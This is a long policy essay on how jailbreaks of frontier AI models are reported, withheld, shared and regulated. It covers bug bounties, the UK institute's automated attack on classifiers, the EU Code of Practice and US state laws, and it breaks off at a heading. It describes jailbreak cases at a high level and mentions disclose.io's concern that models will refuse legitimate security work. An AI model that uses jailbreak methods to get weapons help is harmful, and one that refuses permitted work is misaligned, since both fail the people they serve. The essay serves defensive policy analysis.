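Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing it. If the system is already available to the public, Transluce will generally not delay publication more than 60 days after that notice, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. Transluce promises no minimum delay, so a developer cannot count on the full 60 days. If the attack may also work on other companies' models, Transluce may warn those companies too.

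Transluce mostly studies behavioral flaws, including flattery, deception, manipulation and hate speech. It decides case by case whether to publish its findings and whether to warn anyone first. Its evaluators consider whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in a reasonable time, and whether withholding the finding would make the public safer. Reporting that a chatbot manipulates lonely users may help people choose another product without helping attackers, and in that case delay mainly protects the developer. A narrow jailbreak that only produces insults would probably be treated the same way, and its developer might get no advance warning.

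Transluce decides what to release separately from when to release it. It aims to publish representative examples that others can reproduce, but it may withhold some attack strings to check later whether the developer fixed the weakness or only blocked the published examples. It may also withhold details that would mainly help malicious users, especially for open-weight models that no one can patch.

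Transluce may skip advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy offering safe harbor, or that has a pattern of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to adopt such policies, although third parties could be harmed if a dangerous attack became public without warning. Transluce also acknowledges that a contract may override these rules. Evaluators who get privileged access to a model sometimes sign nondisclosure agreements, and in those cases Transluce promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows.

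The policy is based on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce's description of the requirement mentions no deadline, and the 60 days come from its own policy. As described, the requirement does not oblige the developer to answer.

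SecureBio, another evaluator that follows AEF-1, puts more weight on what to withhold. It decides which biological material is too hazardous to release by consulting a refusal set called BioTIER, outside experts, or both. Developers may not redact its results to hide poor performance, and when SecureBio cuts something, it states whether the cut materially affects its conclusions.

### Where an outsider can send a jailbreak

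All of these procedures depend on somebody at the company reading the report. The most welcoming channel at a large developer is fairly new and quite narrow. When Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic announced a program on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks they find in that model. The program doesn't pay researchers, and the announcement doesn't mention confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can take part without a nondisclosure agreement, that researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and that they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

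Those terms come close to what Longpre and Appel ask for, but only for one model and one kind of harm. For jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic runs a bounty that researchers must apply to join and that keeps their findings confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, because the cyber program followed the government's intervention over Fable 5. Anthropic might reply that a leaked recipe for a pathogen would be worse than a leaked software exploit.

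OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its standing safety bounty, but it sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms and invites researchers to apply. It may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have discrete fixes. In an older version of its security bounty rules, on Bugcrowd in 2024, OpenAI kept model safety problems separate on the grounds that they are not individual bugs a company can fix directly. It asked people to report them through another form. Whether jailbreaks can be fixed in time is disputed, but the argument concerns payment more than reporting, since a company can read a report about a problem it can't solve quickly.

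Google has documented its exclusions for longer. Its criteria for AI products (Google, 2023) ruled out reports of a model doing something harmful that other tools could already do, such as answering a dangerous question whose answer was online. This is close to the modern idea of capability gain. But the criteria also excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session and sent them to a separate reporting channel, so even a jailbreak that unlocked something new would not have earned a reward. Google's later review of the program, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, treated jailbreaks as out of scope and described how hard it was to confirm reports. If an attack fails when staff try it, they may have made a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the attack may work only once in a hundred attempts. Researchers kept asking Google to widen the scope.

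A standard report with a measured success rate addresses a good part of this difficulty. Google's bounty still excluded jailbreaks in July 2025, though the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) recorded that it accepted several other kinds of attack on models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported the same exclusion in August 2026. They also tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form that comes with no promise of action. Neither tool lets the user describe a method of attack rather than a particular bad answer, so a universal jailbreak would reach Google as an isolated complaint, if at all.

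The evidence about Meta's bounties comes from outside the company. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that they covered only privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave listed Meta among the developers that exclude jailbreaks.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, does offer an address. In a contact file on its website in early 2026, xAI directed product security flaws to a paid bounty on HackerOne and jailbreaks to an email account for its safety team. So it excluded jailbreaks from the bounty while still inviting people to report them. "We take every report seriously," the company adds in xAI's *Trust & Safety* page.

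Barton-Cooper writes that in October 2025 he sent that address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. His experience does not establish how xAI handles other reports, and its staff may have acted on his without telling him. But he had no way to find out, which is the problem Longpre and Appel see with providing only an email address. They want an interface where a researcher, anonymous if necessary, can follow the case while the developer reproduces the flaw and works on a fix.

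Some independent programs accept jailbreak reports that developers' own bounties reject. Mozilla's bounty program, 0DIN, takes jailbreaks for any company's model. In June 2026, it claimed that it already had 11 for Fable 5 when another one made the news. If the claim is right, outsiders had found far more jailbreaks than the public episode suggested. A third party can log and verify such reports, but the developer still has to fix the problem.

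### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to replace short, specialized campaigns with paid channels that stay open all year and cover every severe kind of misuse. They do not think this will be enough, because each company would still control its own channel. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC.

A researcher would pass an identity check, then submit the jailbreak once, to the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would grade it against a common standard, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were as dangerous as they looked. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously and start a limited embargo. During the embargo, it could host shared data for training classifiers, so that one company's fix helped the others. Afterwards, it would help the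 researcher publish under their own name, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how often each model was broken and how long the fixes took.

This goes well beyond FLARE-AI, which delivers reports but does not grade or pay for them. It would also fix a current weakness, which is that a researcher who has signed one company's confidentiality terms may be unable to warn another company. The Frontier Model Forum has already brokered an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it.

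The clearinghouse would be harder to keep independent than the comparison with CERT/CC implies, because developers would pay the bounties and help write the grading standard, and they would have an interest in low grades. It would also hold working attacks on the world's most capable models, and few organizations are equipped to guard such a collection.

A more basic objection is that developers may prefer not to receive reports at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave raise this objection themselves, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company worried about this has a reason to leave a report unanswered. As evidence that the worry exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI later retreated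 from that support.

The testimony is evidence that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. An overworked safety team would explain an unanswered email just as well. The incentive to ignore a report is also strongest when the report arrives privately and the developer holds the only official record of it. A report sent through CERT/CC or a clearinghouse leaves a dated record elsewhere, which a plaintiff might find whether or not the developer replied, so ignoring it seems riskier. But a company could still refuse to join a clearinghouse, because nothing in the proposal compels it to.

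CERT/CC and Transluce use a deadline to deal with developers who don't reply. After 45 or 60 days they can publish without the developer's cooperation, which gives the company a reason to respond. With most software, users who read about a published flaw can at least switch off the program or shield it from the internet. The people whom a jailbroken model might harm can't do either, so if the attack still works when the embargo ends, publishing its details puts them at risk in order to pressure the developer.

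## The case for restricting access to the strongest attacks

Supporters of restriction would keep the details of some jailbreaks from the public indefinitely, even after the developer has had time to respond. These are attacks that get a model to give real help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, where a single successful user could harm many people.

An embargo makes sense if fixing the jailbreak removes the danger, but fixes are rarely complete. The model's answers are also dangerous in themselves, since a transcript with accurate instructions for producing a pathogen is just as useful to a malicious reader after the fix.

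Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize company secrecy, but they write that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media is unsafe because others could use it to harvest dangerous information before the developer patches the model. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Such people could copy a published prompt but would probably struggle to develop a new attack on a well-defended model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say where the group learned its techniques, so the reports are evidence of demand for jailbreaks rather than of harm from research papers.

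On CNAS's proposed severity scale, a jailbreak is more serious the more people can obtain or reproduce it, so publishing it raises its severity. CNAS wants a government process that would, among other things, authorize public disclosure in a way that minimizes the security risk. CNAS does not say whether a researcher who had never gone to the government would need that authorization.

### Bounties that require silence

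The main restricted channels for biological jailbreaks are the bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the March terms of its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers and draws out detailed answers to harmful biological questions. Researchers apply to join, and Anthropic gives those it accepts free access to a test version of its latest model and classifiers.

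Participants must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. They may tell the public that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's permission to disclose test questions, details of the classifiers, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely for its safety research and related purposes.

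OpenAI's terms are similar. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biology questions. OpenAI invited vetted specialists and also considered new applicants. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this an ongoing private program, extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The April agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". The July announcement says participants will sign an agreement but does not describe its contents.

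Bounties can keep jailbreaks away from people who would misuse them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. That is a good reason to pay researchers, but it does not explain why they should stay silent after the fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements in practice protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Under the older arrangement for software flaws, researchers accepted an embargo of a few months but could still privately warn other affected parties. Legal scholars have documented a similar drift toward secrecy in ordinary software bounties. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when payment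 is uncertain.

Anthropic could reply that a "resolved" jailbreak is often only blocked, and that the old prompt shows other attackers where to look for weaknesses. That would justify keeping the prompt secret, but not stopping a researcher from saying that they broke the model in March and that it wasn't fixed until June.

The rules are especially awkward when one jailbreak affects several companies. Suppose a researcher has joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties and finds a prompt that defeats both companies' models. Once the researcher reports it to Anthropic, the terms appear to forbid telling OpenAI without Anthropic's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the situation legally ambiguous. Anthropic could consent or warn OpenAI, but the safety of OpenAI's model would then depend on a competitor's decision. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that the agreements prevent researchers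 from informing governments.

Researchers who agree to stay silent also lose leverage. CERT/CC and Transluce can publish if a company does nothing, but a researcher bound by an agreement with no end date cannot. Even established testers have limited influence. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but set their own timetables for improving safeguards and do not guarantee they will act on a finding.

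Strict secrecy rules may deter some researchers from joining bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the comments about the GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum, as largely critical, and quote one user with relevant interests who thought a nondisclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments are weak evidence of how many capable people decline to take part. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead, and to that extent strict secrecy leads to the open publication that the companies want to avoid.

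They propose a narrower agreement that keeps full prompts and harmful answers private but eventually lets researchers describe their work in general terms. It would also let researchers tell governments about a jailbreak and report it to other developers whose models it affects. Anthropic already allows publication and reports to other companies under its open program for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, so such terms can evidently work for at least some severe risks.

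The exception for other developers would need limits. If a researcher sent a working biological jailbreak to every company that might be affected, it would reach some with poor security and some that could not patch their open-weight models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that could choose the recipients instead of leaving that to the individual researcher, but it does not exist yet.

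### Test questions for vetted researchers

The bounties restrict access to datasets as well as to jailbreaks. Anthropic gives its biology questions only to accepted participants and forbids them from sharing the questions. By contrast, FAR.AI published its ClearHarm questions about weapons.

The difference may be reasonable because questions vary in how much they reveal. A reader learns almost nothing from a general request for help with a weapon, but can learn from a specialist's question about a particular step which steps are difficult and what a knowledgeable person would ask next. When the UK AI Security Institute published an attack in February 2026, it illustrated the announcement with a request from a public dataset and noted that the questions it actually uses are typically much longer and more detailed.

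Secrecy can also keep developers from preparing for a test, which was part of MLCommons's reason for hiding its attacks. That reason is much weaker for a bounty, because the developer being tested wrote or chose the questions.

Outsiders have little way to check what a good result means. Anthropic's testers had found no universal jailbreak by January 2026, but to judge how impressive that was, a reader would need to know how hard the questions were and how complete an answer had to be to count. Anthropic grades bounty submissions with an internal rubric and at its sole discretion, so participants may not know either.

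A dataset's owner could let independent researchers inspect it without releasing it to everyone, but someone then has to decide who qualifies. A company can check applicants and bind them by contract, but it may prefer applicants who are friendly to it. ADVERSA offered materials on request. An author who does this has to judge strangers' credentials and can do little if one of them shares the files.

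### What the UK institute published and withheld

A paper can also report an attack without giving readers everything they need to repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) did this on 17 February 2026 with an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against very well-defended systems. Its announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, presents the method as the first automated attack known to succeed against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking those classifiers, with only one complete success.

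The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI, whose defenses it had attacked, about the attack before publishing it. Both companies developed specific countermeasures and kept working with the institute to test their defenses. The institute writes that the attack has implications for anyone trying to secure an AI system, but its announcement does not give the length of an embargo or mention advance notice to any other developer. Other developers may therefore have learned of the attack only when the public did.

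The institute published a paper describing the general approach, with success rates, approximate costs and advice for defenders. It recommended that companies look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one separately. The institute withheld the attack strings, the code and some details of the algorithm to reduce the risk of proliferation. Companies can follow the advice without the withheld material, but they would find it harder to confirm that their new monitoring works.

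Readers have somewhat more reason to trust this result than they usually do when authors withhold an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI each confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind that had succeeded against the defense. Anthropic also confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. Neither company had an obvious interest in exaggerating the failure of its own safeguards. There is less evidence about the countermeasures, because the announcement says that the companies built them but not how well they performed.

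The missing details offer more protection the harder they are to work out. According to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects that an ordinary account would probably be banned after repeated classifier warnings. A casual attacker would therefore probably struggle to carry out the attack using the paper.

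They are less reassuring about a well-funded group with many accounts and plenty of time. Software such as Jailbreak Foundry may also make the attack quicker to rebuild from the paper. A university team that wants to test a new defense faces the same obstacles as the attacker, and may not have the institute's help.

### Sharing among companies

Developers can also share attacks with one another privately. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example of a vulnerability. Threat information includes details about particular attackers, and the capabilities include helping to develop weapons and acting autonomously.

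Sharing is voluntary, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and the Forum spent about a year working out the scope of the sharing with the companies' experts and lawyers. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories", and that this has helped them improve their models' safety.

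The arrangement could solve part of the problem with the bounties, since Anthropic can warn OpenAI about a jailbreak that a participant may not disclose. But the agreement is voluntary, so Anthropic decides whether to give that warning, and many companies that might need it are not included. The Forum's executive director told a congressional subcommittee that its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but did not name SpaceXAI (Meserole, 2026). A general statement that members have shared information also doesn't give outsiders enough detail to judge whether a warning about a particular jailbreak reached everyone affected, and how quickly.

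Competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law, which forbids them from cooperating in ways that restrict competition. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. In June, Representative Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill.

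Latta's text would let organizations outside the federal government exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks. "Assistance" includes software and data, so attack code and datasets could qualify. The organizations would have to act in good faith and only for security purposes, and a recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses. If someone sued, the company claiming the exemption would have to prove it had met the conditions. The Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could ask a court to stop exchanges they considered anticompetitive or not in good faith.

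The listed risks include a model's potential to substantially facilitate the development of biological, chemical or offensive cyber weapons, though the amendment never uses the word "jailbreak". A jailbreak that unlocked such help would probably qualify, unlike one that only produced insults. The exemption covers only antitrust law, so it would not release a bounty participant from a nondisclosure agreement. The amendment also does not address whether anyone may publish an attack.

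Besides sharing jailbreaks, companies could use the exemption to coordinate on delaying or limiting the development or release of AI. They would first have to give the Attorney General and the FTC written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction, and the government would have to withhold those notices from the public. The amendment says that the provision on exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but it does not repeat this for coordinated delays.

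It is unclear what became of Latta's text. In July, the House Rules Committee drew up a rule for the defense bill that let members offer only the amendments on its list, so submitting an amendment did not guarantee a vote. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had separately secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in the year.

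Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies were still questioning that month whether this would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

That objection is stronger against joint delays than against warnings about jailbreaks, which Forum members were already exchanging without a special exemption. Smaller companies still have reason to worry about private warnings, because a developer outside the Forum may have the same flaw in its model and learn of it last. Latta's exemption would allow the large companies to warn that developer but would not require them to.

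## The case for holding developers responsible for known attacks

Supporters of developer responsibility want rules that require companies to act on known attacks, which Latta's exemption would only permit. Nobody can withdraw an attack once it is public, but the developer of the attacked model can still strengthen its safeguards, ban accounts that use the attack or take the model offline. Supporters argue that the developer should have this duty because it can do the most to reduce the harm.

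This view does not depend on whether the researcher was right to publish. Someone can think the release was reckless and still blame the developer if the same attack works three months later. FAR.AI's minimal standard, with its list of readily accessible jailbreaks, is a simple version of this view.

A rule holding developers responsible for known attacks can require them to test their models against attacks already in circulation, respond when a new one appears, and report or publish the results. European and American texts cover testing and reporting in some detail, but none specifies how many days developers have to fix a jailbreak.

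### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err.

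That comes close to describing a jailbreak, but the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually a customer with a valid account, so a provider could argue that no "unauthorised third party" was involved. A regulator could answer that having an account does not authorize a customer to jailbreak the chatbot. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal difficulties and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

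Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems, and a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The article also offers no protection against jailbreaks yet, because a 2026 amending law postponed the high-risk duties. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the reasons for that law. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

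Article 55 matters more for the best-known chatbots. It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could seriously affect public health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU. Providers must evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the date these duties began.

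Article 55 does not mention jailbreaks or robustness, so a provider has to infer from the duties to test and mitigate that its safeguards must withstand published attacks. A voluntary code written to help providers comply gives more guidance.

### Jailbreaks in the Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can meet Article 55 of the EU AI Act. CSET considers its Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The European Commission notes that the chapter concerns only a small number of providers. A company that does not sign the code must still comply with the Act in some other way, and signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter,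 and Meta declined to sign.

The Code requires signatories to adopt safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. When signatories evaluate those safeguards, they must consider how far anyone has already circumvented them and how likely the safeguards are to weaken in future.

The Code requires testers to at least match the ability of the relevant "misuse actors" to draw dangerous capabilities out of the model. It does not list public attacks that a model must withstand, but anyone can download a tool from a public code site, so a signatory would struggle to defend an evaluation that left out a well-known one. This is probably the strongest basis in the Code for requiring tests against published jailbreaks, although it rests on an inference.

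The duty covers only systemic risks. Every signatory must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also look for other systemic risks. A jailbreak that produces only insults would ordinarily fall outside the chapter, no matter how many people used it.

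After release, signatories must keep gathering information about the model. They must consider methods such as bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and "monitoring software repositories, known malware, public forums, and/or social media", but they may choose others. This comes closer than any of the other texts to requiring developers to look for attack tooling instead of waiting for a report.

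When a signatory releases a model, it gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. In the report, the signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasoning, it must update the report.

A new jailbreak may or may not undermine a company's argument that its model is safe. Suppose the company argued that the model was safe because its classifiers blocked questions about pathogens. A public tool that defeats the classifiers would invalidate that argument. If the company had instead shown that the model knew too little biology to help anyone, the same tool would change very little. The company's responsibility for a known attack therefore depends on how much it relied on its safeguards, which seems right,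 although outsiders may not know what the company argued.

The Code gives the signatory "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, and then five business days to send the confirmed version to the AI Office. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the signatory must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A company could tell the AI Office that a public jailbreak still works and lawfully leave the details out of its public summary.

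### Outside evaluators and their protection

A developer that tests its own safeguards has an interest in the result, so the Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model before release. A developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed this process. It is also exempt if it searches early for qualified evaluators and cannot find any, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

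Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. Having both helps an evaluator judge a jailbreak, because if the version with the fewest safeguards cannot give useful help with a weapon, neither can the jailbroken one.

The company may not train its models on the evaluators' inputs or the resulting outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This keeps a test from losing its value as soon as someone runs it, which was also a concern for MLCommons. But a company may therefore need an evaluator's consent to use the transcripts of a successful attack to strengthen the model.

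The Code also forbids "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing or for publishing their findings. They have to meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and they delete any that they come across.
- They do not use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.
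- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure must not let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, which is about six weeks and close to CERT/CC's usual 45 days. The Code allows a longer delay where it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. A company could invoke that exception for almost any universal jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons, and the Code sets no limit on the extra delay.

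The protection covers independent evaluators, whom companies choose under published criteria. A hobbyist who posts a tool without having applied would probably not qualify. It is also unclear whether participants in Anthropic's bounty qualify. If they do, the bounty's ban on disclosing even fixed jailbreaks would be hard to reconcile with a 30-day limit. The Code does not address whether anyone should publish attack tools.

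### NIST's draft and the state laws

The closest American counterpart to the Code is NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, which addresses developers whose models could serve both ordinary and dangerous purposes. It offers what NIST calls "voluntary best practices" for identifying, measuring and mitigating risks throughout a model's life. The January 2025 version is the second public draft, which NIST prepared after more than 70 experts commented on the first.

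NIST closed the second consultation on 15 March 2025. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records no final version after that. In August 2026, disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* still called the document a draft. Developers are not required to follow it.

State law is more demanding. Disclose.io examined ten bills from seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. The bills generally require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. Some also require audits. None of the bills places duties on researchers, creates a new offense for them or gives them a safe harbor.

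Under California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. They do not include the publication of a working jailbreak.

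A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, California also requires that the model be "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Disclose.io concludes that this plainly excludes an attack directed by a human. A break-in by a criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot and supervises every step would therefore not count, whatever the damage. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is a separate category, which can apply even when a human is in charge throughout.

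SB 53 may do more about jailbreaks through its rules on safety frameworks than through incident reports. A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promises in its framework to test against jailbreaks or fix them promptly, the state can enforce that promise. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping their frameworks vague, so the law also gives them some reason to promise less.

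New York's RAISE Act uses similar definitions and applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, uses the same revenue threshold. It requires reports within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to *Policy Pulse*. Illinois is the first state to require annual safety audits by independent third parties. An auditor could check whether a company had tested against public attacks, although the law leaves much to the company's own framework.

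Michigan's HB 4668, which has not become law, uses broader wording. It covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model," so it would include the supervised break-in if that caused more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But disclose.io points out that the phrase does not distinguish a criminal from a security tester who has the owner's permission. Connecticut addresses this by defining a cyberattack as access without authorization.

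Disclose.io worries that duties on developers will make their models refuse more legitimate security work. A company that has to show regulators how it reduces the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request, and usually no legal reason to check whether the user has permission. Disclose.io presents this as its own inference, and companies were already refusing such requests before the bills existed. Still, this is a real drawback of the approach, because blocking more requests is often the easiest way for a developer to show that it has responded to a jailbreak.

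### What the companies promise

The companies' own frameworks vary considerably and change often. None of the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 named a set of public attacks that a model had to withstand before release.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained the most direct promise about new jailbreaks. For models that needed ASL-3 protections, the company had to show through adversarial testing that attackers with realistic resources were very unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help. It also had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep them from meaningfully increasing an adversary's ability to cause a catastrophe. A deadline based on harm is sensible but hard for an outsider to enforce.

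Anthropic then rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and periodic risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic can use the risk reports to publish what it learned from an attack, but customers who want to know whether a jailbreak tool released this week still works need an answer before the next report.

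OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework came closest to mentioning tests against published attacks. It listed results from public jailbreak benchmarks, and jailbreaks found in earlier deployments, as examples of evidence that a safeguard works. These were suggestions, and the framework set no deadline for a response. OpenAI did promise to publish information about its testing alongside major releases. Its July 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6 disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had developed universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours.

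The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required the company to review a written safety argument before releasing a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability. The company had to assess how robust its safeguards were, and could revise the argument after release. The framework did not name any public attacks or set a deadline for fixing one. It committed the company to sharing information about serious, unresolved risks with governments, but not with the public.

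In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* criticized Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, which did not commit the company to public disclosure. People testing the released models therefore could not compare their results with what Meta had found before release.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a number, which is unusual. Before deployment, a system had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in xAI's tests. The company also listed steps it might take in an emergency, including revoking accounts and shutting a system down. A 5% limit is easy to check, but the result depends heavily on the attacks in the test, and a single universal jailbreak discovered later could raise the rate far above it.

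Grades in the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, follow a similar order. The domains below are those most relevant to testing safeguards, promising to maintain them and publishing the results.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
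| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | D |

Since the previous edition, OpenAI's overall grade had fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F, while Meta's had risen from D to D+. The institute's main criticism, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), is that the largest companies weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Axios takes this to mean that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

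No domain in the index covers only jailbreaks, so a good grade does not mean that a model resists public attacks. Anthropic's B- for its framework is a broad judgment of the company's plans. FAR.AI's leaderboard is a better guide to whether someone can break a particular model with a prompt from the internet, although it does not measure how quickly the developer will respond to the next such prompt.

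### A tool appears on a Monday

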